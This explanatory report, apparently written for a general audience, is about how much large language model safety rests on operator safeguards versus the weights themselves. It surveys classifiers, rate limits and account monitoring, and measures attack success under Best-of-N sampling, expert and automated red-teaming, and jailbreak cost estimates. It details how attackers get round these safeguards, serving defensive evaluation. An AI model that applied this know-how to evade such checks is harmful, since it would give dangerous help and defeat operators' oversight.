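# How much the safety of large language models depends on restricting attackers' access

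## Which protections belong to the model, and which to its operator?

A large language model produces text by applying billions of numbers, called weights, to the text so far. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. These are called hosted models, and the company that runs one is its operator. Anthropic offers its Claude models this way. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. These are called open-weight models.

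Either sort of model may be able to help with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers, so developers train their models to refuse. Operators of hosted models also add filters, identity checks and monitoring. People who want this help anyway look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its training or configuration should have led it to refuse.

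When a hosted model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model's weights or from protections the operator runs around them, and the user often can't tell which. The difference starts to matter when someone else runs the weights, because the operator's protections don't come with them. Intrinsic robustness is the resistance to misuse that lies in the weights and remains when all the operator's protections are gone. An operator-run safeguard is a protection outside the model that works only while the operator runs the model. Access restriction is the broadest of these terms and covers any limit on what an attacker can see, send or change, from hiding the weights to closing an account.

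One Anthropic product line clearly shows the split between the model's protections and its operator's. In June 2026 the company launched a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models used to decide whether to block a request or an answer. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, was the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

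For the versions in between, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how far apart two products with identical weights can be. Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5.1 performs on cyber tasks almost exactly like Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, for the simple reason that on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers whatever the classifiers flag. (Nobody was trying to get round the classifiers in that comparison.)

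### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for practical help with a biological weapon. The route below is a composite, since companies handle such requests differently, but it is close to the one that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes for a hypothetical developer.

The person first needs an account, and the operator may check who is opening it. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, the identity check is mainly meant to make it hard, and a little risky, for someone who has been banned to open another account. Such a check can enforce only what the operator can verify. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it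 shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period, regardless of their content. It reduces the attacker's query budget, the number of requests an attacker can send before giving up or before the operator steps in. This helps because an attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts than with one.

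The operator then puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. In them, the operator can tell the model what product it is part of and which topics need care.

An input classifier checks a request before the user receives any answer. In the hypothetical design, it runs on every request, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs the incident. Anthropic's cyber safeguard for Fable 5.1 has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic using little compute by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A trained language-model classifier then checks the requests that the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether a request is blocked. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably innocent, which inconveniences honest users.

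If the request gets this far, the model may still refuse. Developers train it to do this using feedback from human or AI raters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes such training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. This is why separate monitors on requests and answers are now standard for frontier models. Filtering the training data can also make the weights safer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count it among the safeguards "baked into the model parameters". A model that was never trained on the relevant virology can reveal less of it, whatever anyone asks.

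An output classifier then checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. This helps when a question looks harmless without its answer.

The last layer is account-level monitoring, in which operators keep logs and search them for patterns across many requests or accounts. Operators can't recall an answer that has already gone out, but they can take away the person's account. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans them, while a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests.

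A model may have several operators at once. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI providers run on their servers, lists a filter for suspected child-abuse images that Google's cloud platform applies to Anthropic's models, separately from anything Anthropic does. It also lists guardrail tools from OpenAI for which the customer building the application has to write the rules. So the same weights can have different protections depending on which service a request goes through.

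If the same person downloads the weights instead, the model's trained refusals and any gaps in its knowledge come with the download, but every other protection on the list stays with the operator. No one checks an account, and only the speed of the hardware limits the rate of use. The downloader writes the system prompt, decides whether to install classifiers, and keeps any logs on their own disk.

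Classifiers are hard to sort, but they count as operator-run safeguards because someone who downloads the model can leave the classifier off, and the model will answer exactly as before. This would be true even of a classifier that no known attack could fool. Such a classifier would be as robust as anything in the weights in the sense that it wouldn't depend on secrecy, and its developer could publish it with the model without making it less accurate. An activation probe is also an operator-run safeguard. Although it reads the model's internal activations, removing it doesn't change the model.

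The system prompt is harder to assign to one or the other. The operator supplies the words, but they have an effect only because the model was trained to respond to them. Repairs also involve both. In the hypothetical design, newly discovered jailbreaks go into the training data for both the assistant and the classifiers, with updates every 24 hours. Part of each repair therefore ends up in the model's weights, but only the hosted copy is updated, and copies downloaded earlier stay as they were.

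Someone who downloads a model can also remove its trained refusal by altering the weights, which arguably makes the distinction between the two kinds of protection less sharp than it looks. But removing a trained behaviour takes some effort, whereas leaving out a classifier takes none, and the amount of effort is a measurable property of the model.

### What an attacker can see, change and spend

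Security researchers sort attackers by access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in each number would shift the output) and the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further on new examples. Policy work uses the same levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) matches them to what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "appropriate" access for outside evaluators.

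The ladder combines seeing a model's parameters with changing them, but an attacker may be able to do only one. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let white-box attackers see every parameter but not fine-tune the model, so even these attackers can only write prompts. Some companies, by contrast, let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface (Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example) without showing them its weights.

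Intrinsic robustness has two parts, depending on whether the attacker can change the model. Prompt robustness is an unaltered model's ability to withstand hostile prompts. Tamper resistance is a model's ability to withstand an attacker who can change its weights or internal activations. A model can have the first without the second. Its training might hold against every prompt anyone has tried, yet a modest amount of further training on harmful examples might still undo it, because refusing well doesn't make the refusal hard to erase. Bengio and colleagues report that bad actors can disable the safeguards of open-weight models by such retraining. An operator who hosts a model without offering fine-tuning can mostly rely on prompt robustness. Once the weights are released, a determined attacker will target whichever of the two is weaker.

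The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate: the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden help, under a stated access level and budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability. In simplified form,

α = E[ s(R; P) ], with P drawn from D.

Here P is a forbidden request, D is the population of requests of interest, R is the response the attack gets from the system, and s is 1 if R really gives the forbidden help and 0 otherwise. The definition also includes the conditions of the attack (access, information, resources). Testers can only estimate α, by using a finite list of requests in place of D and a human or automated judge in place of s, and reporting the average.

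Two reported attack success rates can differ because of the list of prompts, the judge, the system's settings or the number of tries, even when there is no difference in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. They also leave out attacks that use the weights or a fine-tuning interface because these need a different set-up, so comparisons between a rate for prompts and a rate for tampering deserve extra suspicion.

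Budgets in actual tests vary widely. Anthropic's automated attacker for Fable 5.1 gets 400 calls per session, with feedback each time on whether the safeguards blocked it. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the same model. It found no universal jailbreak (one jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden requests) and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Clymer and colleagues prefer to replace the single rate with a plot of how many forbidden requests an attacker gets fulfilled against the hours spent. The plot is harder to quote but closer to what an operator needs to know, because many safeguards are meant to waste the attacker's time.

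### Taking protections away one at a time

The counterfactual test of how much safety depends on a given protection is to remove that protection, hold everything else fixed, and measure the change in attack success.

Anthropic has published a similar comparison for the system prompt. Testers gave Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the production classifiers off. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of the responses were harmful. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the system prompt, the share was 0.47%, lower by a factor of about eleven, while refusals of innocent requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The testers did not use jailbreaks, and the grading was deliberately strict, so we can infer little from these figures about how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

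The scores show that an outer layer of protection can hide a weakness in the model itself. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest score of the five Claude models compared. On the website, it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the highest. Testing only the website would have shown no decline from Fable 5, although the score without a system prompt had fallen by more than two points.

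With two kinds of protection, there are four cases to measure. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Every case in this example uses the same requests, the same judge and equally capable attackers.

| Hypothetical attack success | Operator's protections on | Operator's protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training present | 2% | 40% |
| Safety training absent | 30% | 100% |

The share of this model's safety that is due to its operator depends on whether the operator's protections are counted first or last. Together, the operator's protections and the model's safety training reduce attack success by 98 points, from 100% to 2%. Removing the operator's protections from the complete system raises attack success from 2% to 40%, so by this measure they account for 38 points, or 39% of the total reduction. Adding them to the unprotected model lowers attack success from 100%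 to 30%, which is 70 points, or 71% of the total. Both calculations are correct. Safety training likewise accounts for 28 points when added last and 60 when added first. The reductions that each kind of protection achieves by itself add up to 130 points, more than the 98 they achieve together.

The two kinds of protection interact, and the direction of the interaction depends on how one counts. In percentage points, the operator's protections do less when the model already has safety training, reducing successful attacks by 38 points rather than 70. In ratios they do more, cutting successful attacks to a twentieth on top of training, compared with a bit under a third by themselves. If the two worked independently, the complete system would let through 40% of 30%, which is 12%. The invented figure of 2% is lower because, in this example, the filters catch most of the attacks that get past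 the training. If the same disguise fooled both, the figure might have been 25%. Averaging the two orders of counting would attribute 55% of the safety to access, but that number is the result of a convention about averaging, and no decision depends on it.

Specific comparisons are much more useful than a share. An operator deciding whether safety training is worthwhile on a hosted model should compare 2% with 30%. A developer considering publishing the weights should compare 2% with 40% if downloaders will leave the model unchanged, and 2% with nearly 100% if they can easily undo its training. Any benefit from tamper resistance would have to appear in the gap between 40% and 100%.

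Holding everything else fixed is difficult. Attackers adapt, so a fair test lets them develop a new attack for each case instead of reusing the one that suited the complete system. The query budget is also a problem, because rate limits and bans are among the operator's protections. Keeping the same budget when the operator's protections are removed understates their contribution, while increasing it mixes the effect of losing the filters with the effect of extra attempts. It is probably best to report both results. Clymer and colleagues do something similar with bans. Their testers keep their accounts during the main evaluation but receive a time penalty whenever they would have been banned, and a separate team sets the size of the penalty.

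Few people can run the whole test. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders with black-box access cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system, so an ordinary customer of a hosted model sees only the top left cell of the table. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. If a model's weights are open, anyone can measure the right-hand column. The left-hand column then applies only where someone hosts the model behind their own protections, and its values will differ between hosts.

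## How does attack success grow with the number of attempts?

More tries would raise every attack success rate in that hypothetical table, because an attacker needs only one useful answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 999 times may answer it on the thousandth. Varying the request adds more randomness.

### The repeated-attempts formula

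Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and nearly 100% within 10,000. At first the chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth slows as the number of attempts approaches 1/p, which here is 1,000.

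The same attack on the same model can therefore produce almost any attack success rate, depending on how many attempts the tester makes. A tester who makes 100 attempts at this request has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes and might reasonably report a rate of 0%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get the answer.

A rate limit only slows the attacker down. Lowering the limit from 100 attempts a day to 50 means they take twenty days instead of ten to make 1,000 attempts, but their chance of success at the end is still 63%. The delay helps if the operator uses it to close the account or fix the weakness, or if the attacker loses interest. But only a cap on total attempts limits the chance of success itself. Stopping this attacker permanently after 10 attempts would keep their chance to 1%. The cap has to apply to the person rather than the account, since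 ten accounts with 100 attempts each give the attacker the same chance as one account with 1,000. It also has to count only suspicious requests, because an honest customer may send thousands of ordinary ones.

The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. It overestimates an attacker's chance of success if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because a thousand identical attempts then succeed no more often than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In that paper's main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt produced a new response. The formula underestimates the chance of success if the attacker uses what they learn from each refusal to raise p.

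### Easy and hard requests

Some forbidden requests are more likely to get past a model's safeguards than others. Suppose half the requests on a test list have p = 1% and the other half p = 0.001%. The list's attack success rate is the average of the formula over all the requests, and it grows quite differently than it would if every request had the same p.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 0.1% | Easy half (1%) | Hard half (0.001%) | Average of the two halves |
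|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% |

The average success rate nearly levels off between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts because the attack has already succeeded on the easy requests but on few of the hard ones. It begins to succeed on many of the hard requests at around 100,000 attempts. A tester who saw only the nearly flat part of the curve might therefore wrongly conclude that half the requests were safe.

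Putting the average value of p into the formula doesn't give the right answer either. The average here is about 0.5%, and if every request had that chance, the success rate would reach 99% after 1,000 attempts, almost twice the true figure. Two lists with the same success rate at one attempt can have very different rates after many attempts, because the later rates depend on how many requests are very hard.

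The value of a cap also depends on where it falls on the curve. Halving a cap from 1,000 attempts to 500 lowers average success on the mixed list by less than one percentage point, while halving it from 100 to 50 lowers success from 32% to about 20%. An operator who knows the success rate at only one number of attempts can't tell how much a lower cap would help. This is a good reason to publish a curve of success against number of attempts, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends. The curve also shows whether a model that is unlikely to fail on any one attempt holds up under repeated attempts.

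### What repeated sampling achieves in practice

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Best-of-N sampling needs only black-box access. It sends randomly varied versions of one request until an automated check flags an answer as harmful or it has made N attempts. The test set had 159 harmful requests, and people reviewed the flagged answers.

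At 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single plain attempt had worked for 0.6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the gain came in the first 100 attempts, when the rate reached 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, at a cost of $9, 50% on GPT-4o. The rate rose more slowly on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a rate limit would have given its operator more time.

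These models are now outdated, and the test reveals little about the protections around today's models. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter on Google's interface because an attacker would do so too. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added more layers of protection around their strongest models, starting in May and July 2025 respectively. The finding about where the successes come from has lasted better. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The successes were therefore mostly due to chance variation in the model's responses, and the prompts had not made harmful answers its usual response. Xu and colleagues warn more generally that an attack can have a high success rate and still be hard to reproduce.

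Attackers can also need far fewer attempts when they combine repeated sampling with another technique. Adding another known black-box attack to Best-of-N cut the number of attempts needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. A cap of 1,000 attempts would have looked fairly protective against Best-of-N alone, but it would not have kept the combined attack from reaching that success rate.

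Hughes and colleagues found that success roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the rate at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

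Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why a curve of this shape might appear. They assume that the values of p across a test list follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaging the repeated-attempts formula over that distribution gives, for large N,

ASR at N attempts ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α),

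where C is a constant and α describes how many requests have a very small p. The smaller α is, the longer the tail of stubborn requests and the more slowly the remaining failures disappear. If α is 0.4, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. An attack that has reached 50% at 100 attempts would then reach about 80% at 1,000 and 92% at 10,000.

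Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its p, applies the repeated-attempts formula, and averages the results, was off by 12 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a p of zero, so that request's predicted success rate stays at zero for any number of attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate at 1,000 attempts was 93%, while the obvious method predicted 77% and the new one 89%.

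In the same experiments, one attack did better than another on GPT-4.1-mini at a single attempt but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. Anyone choosing between defences based on single-attempt results could therefore guard against the wrong attack.

These curves can overstate attack success because the judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the repeated-attempts formula gives a false success on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues checked for this by hand. Feng and colleagues used two automated judges, which disagreed by four points on the GPT-4.1-mini case, so their reported rates may be somewhat too high.

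Second, the power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speeding-up at very large N to the small size of the test lists. This makes sense because any finite list has a hardest request. Once N is well past 1/p for that request, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, there are no harder requests left to slow the curve. Predicting success at ten times as many attempts seems to work, but predicting it at a thousand times as many from a list of 159 requests would mean guessing about requests that nobody has tested.

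Operators face a related problem when they estimate how a model will behave across millions of different requests, rather than millions of attempts at one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the few test requests most likely to draw out a bad behaviour and extrapolates the trend among them. An average over the test set would be little help, because the operator of a service with a million requests has to account for the one-in-a-million request.

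### How long experts need

An attacker using Best-of-N has to repeat the whole search for every new forbidden request. A universal jailbreak may take a long time to find, but afterwards p is close to 1 for a wide range of requests, and the finder can share it. The natural measure for this kind of attack is the time a skilled person needs to find the first one that works.

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Both had safeguards against biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak. On the later one, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. By the time of the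 report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Both systems would have failed a test with no time limit, so an attack success rate from such a test would not have shown the improvement. But seven hours is one working day for an expert. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, which is probably true, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. A novice can also skip the work if an expert publishes the result.

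The improvement was also narrow. AISI researcher Davies (2025), in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company has done on its defences and which topics it has chosen to defend.

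AISI's figures from 2026 are in the same range. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. According to Penligent, a security vendor, an OpenAI system card for the later GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed those attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

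Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. This doesn't establish a further tenfold improvement, because the testers, their access and the standard for success all differed from those in the earlier test. An unsuccessful search also gives only a lower limit on the time needed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows survival analysis from medical statistics, which suits this kind of data. Doctors use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Applied to jailbreaks, it treats an unbroken system as one whose time to first jailbreak is longer than the test, rather than as unbreakable.

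### Measuring the cost of an attack

Attempts and hours are both proxies for an attacker's cost. *TRACE* (2026) combines cost with success in the simplest way, dividing the average budget spent per request by the attack success rate to get the cost per successful jailbreak. If an attacker averages 20 attempts per request and succeeds on 40% of requests, each success takes 50 attempts on average. *TRACE* then divides the cost per success against a defended model by the cost per success against the undefended one, so a defence that triples it scores 3.

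When every request has the same p and the attacker stops at the first success, the average number of attempts per success is 1/p, whatever the budget. This isn't true of the mixed list of easy and hard requests. An attacker who gives up on each request after 100 attempts makes about 257 attempts per success. One who persists to 1,000 makes about 1,084, because most of the extra attempts go on requests where attempts hardly ever succeed. A sensible attacker with a choice of targets would give up early and move on, but one who needs a particular answer can't. Even the number of attempts per success therefore needs to be reported with the budget.

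*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives each success less credit the more steps it took. This rewards defences that slow attackers down, but the score depends on the choice of discount, which is hard to relate to any actual attacker's resources.

Attempts also differ in how much computation they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those of any helper model, and plots success against this total. Its main summary figure is the average computation per request at which the attack first succeeds on half the list. The paper compares three attacks on ten small open-weight models, with at most 10 queries per request. One attack used the model's gradients, which requires white-box access. Another used a second language model to revise prompts based on the target's answers. The third, which used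 the least computation, relied on ready-made templates.

On a model without safety training, all three attacks reached a 100% success rate within 10 queries. But the gradient attack needed 59 trillion operations to reach 50%, while the template attack needed only 9 trillion. The gap grew with model size. From the smallest to the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tested, the computation needed rose twentyfold for the gradient attack and less than threefold for the template attack.

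Part of the twentyfold rise comes from the larger model's size. It has about 15 times as many weights, so each step of the gradient attack takes roughly 15 times as much compute. The attack also became less successful, with its success rate after 10 queries falling from 99% to 73%, while the template attack's rate fell only from 99% to 94%. Anyone who judged the larger model by the compute needed for the gradient attack would overestimate its protection, because a real attacker would use the easier template attack.

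Ehghaghi and colleagues found that later training made Tulu 3 easier to misuse. Tulu 3 is an open family of models with a published version from each stage of training. After the first stage of instruction training, template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests within 10 queries, and reaching the halfway point took 52 trillion operations. After the last stage, the success rate was 90%, and reaching the halfway point took 26 trillion operations. In another comparison, safety training aimed at ordinary-language attacks increased the computation those attacks needed but reduced the computation needed for the gradient attack. On the safety-trained model, the computation needed for a template attack also varied about fivefold between types of harm.

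Counting the operations an attack uses makes sense when the attacker runs the model. An attacker on a hosted service pays the operator's prices and needs accounts, which may run out long before computing power does. The experiments also left out attacks designed around a particular defence, so a determined attacker would probably need less computation than they suggest.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, priced attacks on hosted models in dollars. In July 2026 their organisation, FAR.AI, tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The imagined attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and pays for about 100 more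 tests only if it does well, so

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

By this measure, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found none in biology for either model, so both were noticeably better protected in that area. The team found no universal jailbreak in any area for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated with 95% confidence that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 per area. That lower limit applies to someone searching at random with FAR.AI's tools, and a better search could cost less.

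For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models that did fail, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 231 of the tester's 500. If we treat each candidate as an independent draw, ten random ones would include a universal jailbreak about 17% of the time, while ten of the tester's would include one more than 99% of the time. The tester hadn't tailored the combinations to a particular model. Matching the tester's ten would take about 340 random candidates, so a little knowledge helps about as much here as a roughly thirtyfold increase in the number of queries.

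None of the 1,500 combinations adapted to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but noted that these can work especially well against the strongest defences. None of the 1,500 was universal against GPT-5.5, yet AISI's researchers had already developed a universal attack on it in six hours. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of this difference, but resisting a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an expert who can adapt.

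### More capable attackers

If skill matters this much, the same number of attempts should achieve more as attackers get better, including when the attacker is a language model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill. The attackers then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using four methods modelled on those of human testers.

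Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' abilities. It was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and fell quickly once the target was more capable. Panfilov and colleagues fitted this with an S-shaped curve, in which the log-odds of success change in proportion to the gap. With the number of attempts fixed at 25, changing the attacker could move the same target from fairly safe to mostly broken.

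A hosted model can therefore become less safe even if it doesn't change. Each new, stronger model that attackers can run themselves raises p for every older target, so a cap on attempts that was strict enough at launch may later be too loose. The strongest attacking models in this study were open models from 2024, and much better ones are now available to download.

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human attackers will become less effective as targets become more capable. The evidence for this is weaker. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition in which people attacked AI agents (models that can take actions as well as answer). The science scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The two results aren't directly comparable, since AISI used attacks by people, whereas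 Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers with small budgets. Panfilov and colleagues also left four early Llama models out of their curve for targets because these were much more robust than their abilities would predict, and they suggest that heavy safety tuning can keep a model robust for longer. This fits AISI's view that robustness comes mostly from the work a developer puts into it, so greater capability alone can't be relied on to make a model hard to jailbreak.

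## How much does it matter that attackers cannot see the weights?

Most of the attackers in those tests saw only the target's answers. Hiding the weights stops attackers from both looking inside the model and changing it, and these two benefits need to be measured separately.

### What each level of access reveals

With outputs only, a failed attempt tells an attacker very little. A refusal reads much the same whether the model nearly complied or was nowhere near it. Suppose one wording of a request succeeds 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%. To find out which is better by counting successes, an attacker would need more than 20,000 attempts with each wording. (This assumes they want an 80% chance of noticing the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.)

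Token probabilities let an attacker make the same comparison with far fewer requests. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first few tokens of an answer often settle whether the model refuses, so their probabilities can show which wording is better from a single request for each. The attacker can then improve a prompt in small steps, even while every answer is still a refusal.

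An attacker who has the weights can practise attacks in private and use gradients to pick out promising changes to a prompt before trying them. Activations can also be informative. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that activations along one direction connected with refusal strongly predicted whether a jailbreak would work.

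### Hosted and open models under the same attacks

One way to look for an effect of access is to run the same attacks on hosted and open models. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, a survey that first appeared in October 2025. They ran 16 black-box attacks with 100 harmful requests on six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on five small open models that they ran themselves. The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on the hosted models and 36.8% of the time on the open ones.

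The gap looks different once we separate what the models did before the attacks from what the attacks changed.

| Share of requests | Models reached through an interface | Open models run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful answer only after the attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answer only before the attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

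The last row is the first plus the second minus the third, apart from rounding. The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, and the 0.8-point difference is well within the margin of error. The open models did worse under attack because they were much more willing to answer plain requests. This disadvantage shrank under attack because the small models often couldn't follow disguised requests that they would have answered in plain words. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but 25% of the disguised ones.

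Hong and colleagues don't attribute the gap to access alone, since the models in the two groups also differ in size, training and the policies of the services that run them. The groups don't exactly match the division between closed and open models, because DeepSeek V3, one of the six models reached through an interface, has public weights. That model had the highest success rate of all eleven, at 49%. Without it, the average for its group would fall from 26.5% to 22%. Success rates within that group ranged from 5% for GPT-5.2 to 49% for DeepSeek V3, a spread several times larger than the gap between the groups.

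The results also depend on how the answers are judged. When the team rescored the saved answers from one attack with a second judge, that judge marked between 3% and 18% as harmful when given the original request, and between 83% and 94% when given the disguised one. A ten-point gap between groups of different models is small compared with that difference, although the main results all used the same judge.

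In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a gap of similar size using 342 requests, nine closed models and five open ones. Attack success averaged 32% on the closed models and 42% on the open ones. But the open models faced four extra attacks. On the 15 attacks that both groups faced, their average falls to 40%. Llama 3.1, a small open model, resisted those 15 attacks better than six of the nine closed models.

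Chen and colleagues examined individual cases and found that some attacks on closed models had triggered the service's content moderation, which stopped the harmful answer. They think such filters probably also explain why OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so well, at 21% and 11%. They didn't count how many attacks the filters stopped, so their results don't show how much of the gap would remain without them. Any protection the filters provided came from safeguards the operator runs, not from hiding the weights.

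Neither comparison could have isolated the effect of hidden weights, because the shared attacks used only outputs, and an attacker who doesn't look at the weights gains nothing from their being public. A fair test requires attacking the same model with different amounts of information.

### One model at several levels of access

Hong and colleagues come close to such a test, because they also attacked the five open models with four methods that need access to more than the models' outputs. The table gives the average success rate over the five models. A step can involve more than one evaluation of the model, so the budgets are only roughly comparable.

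| What the attack uses | Attack | Budget per request | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | None | 1 query | 36.0% |
| Outputs only | Average of 16 attacks | Varies by attack | 36.8% |
| Outputs only | GPTFUZZER | At most 10 queries | 84.6% |
| Scores for possible next tokens | IFSJ | 128 steps | 72.2% |
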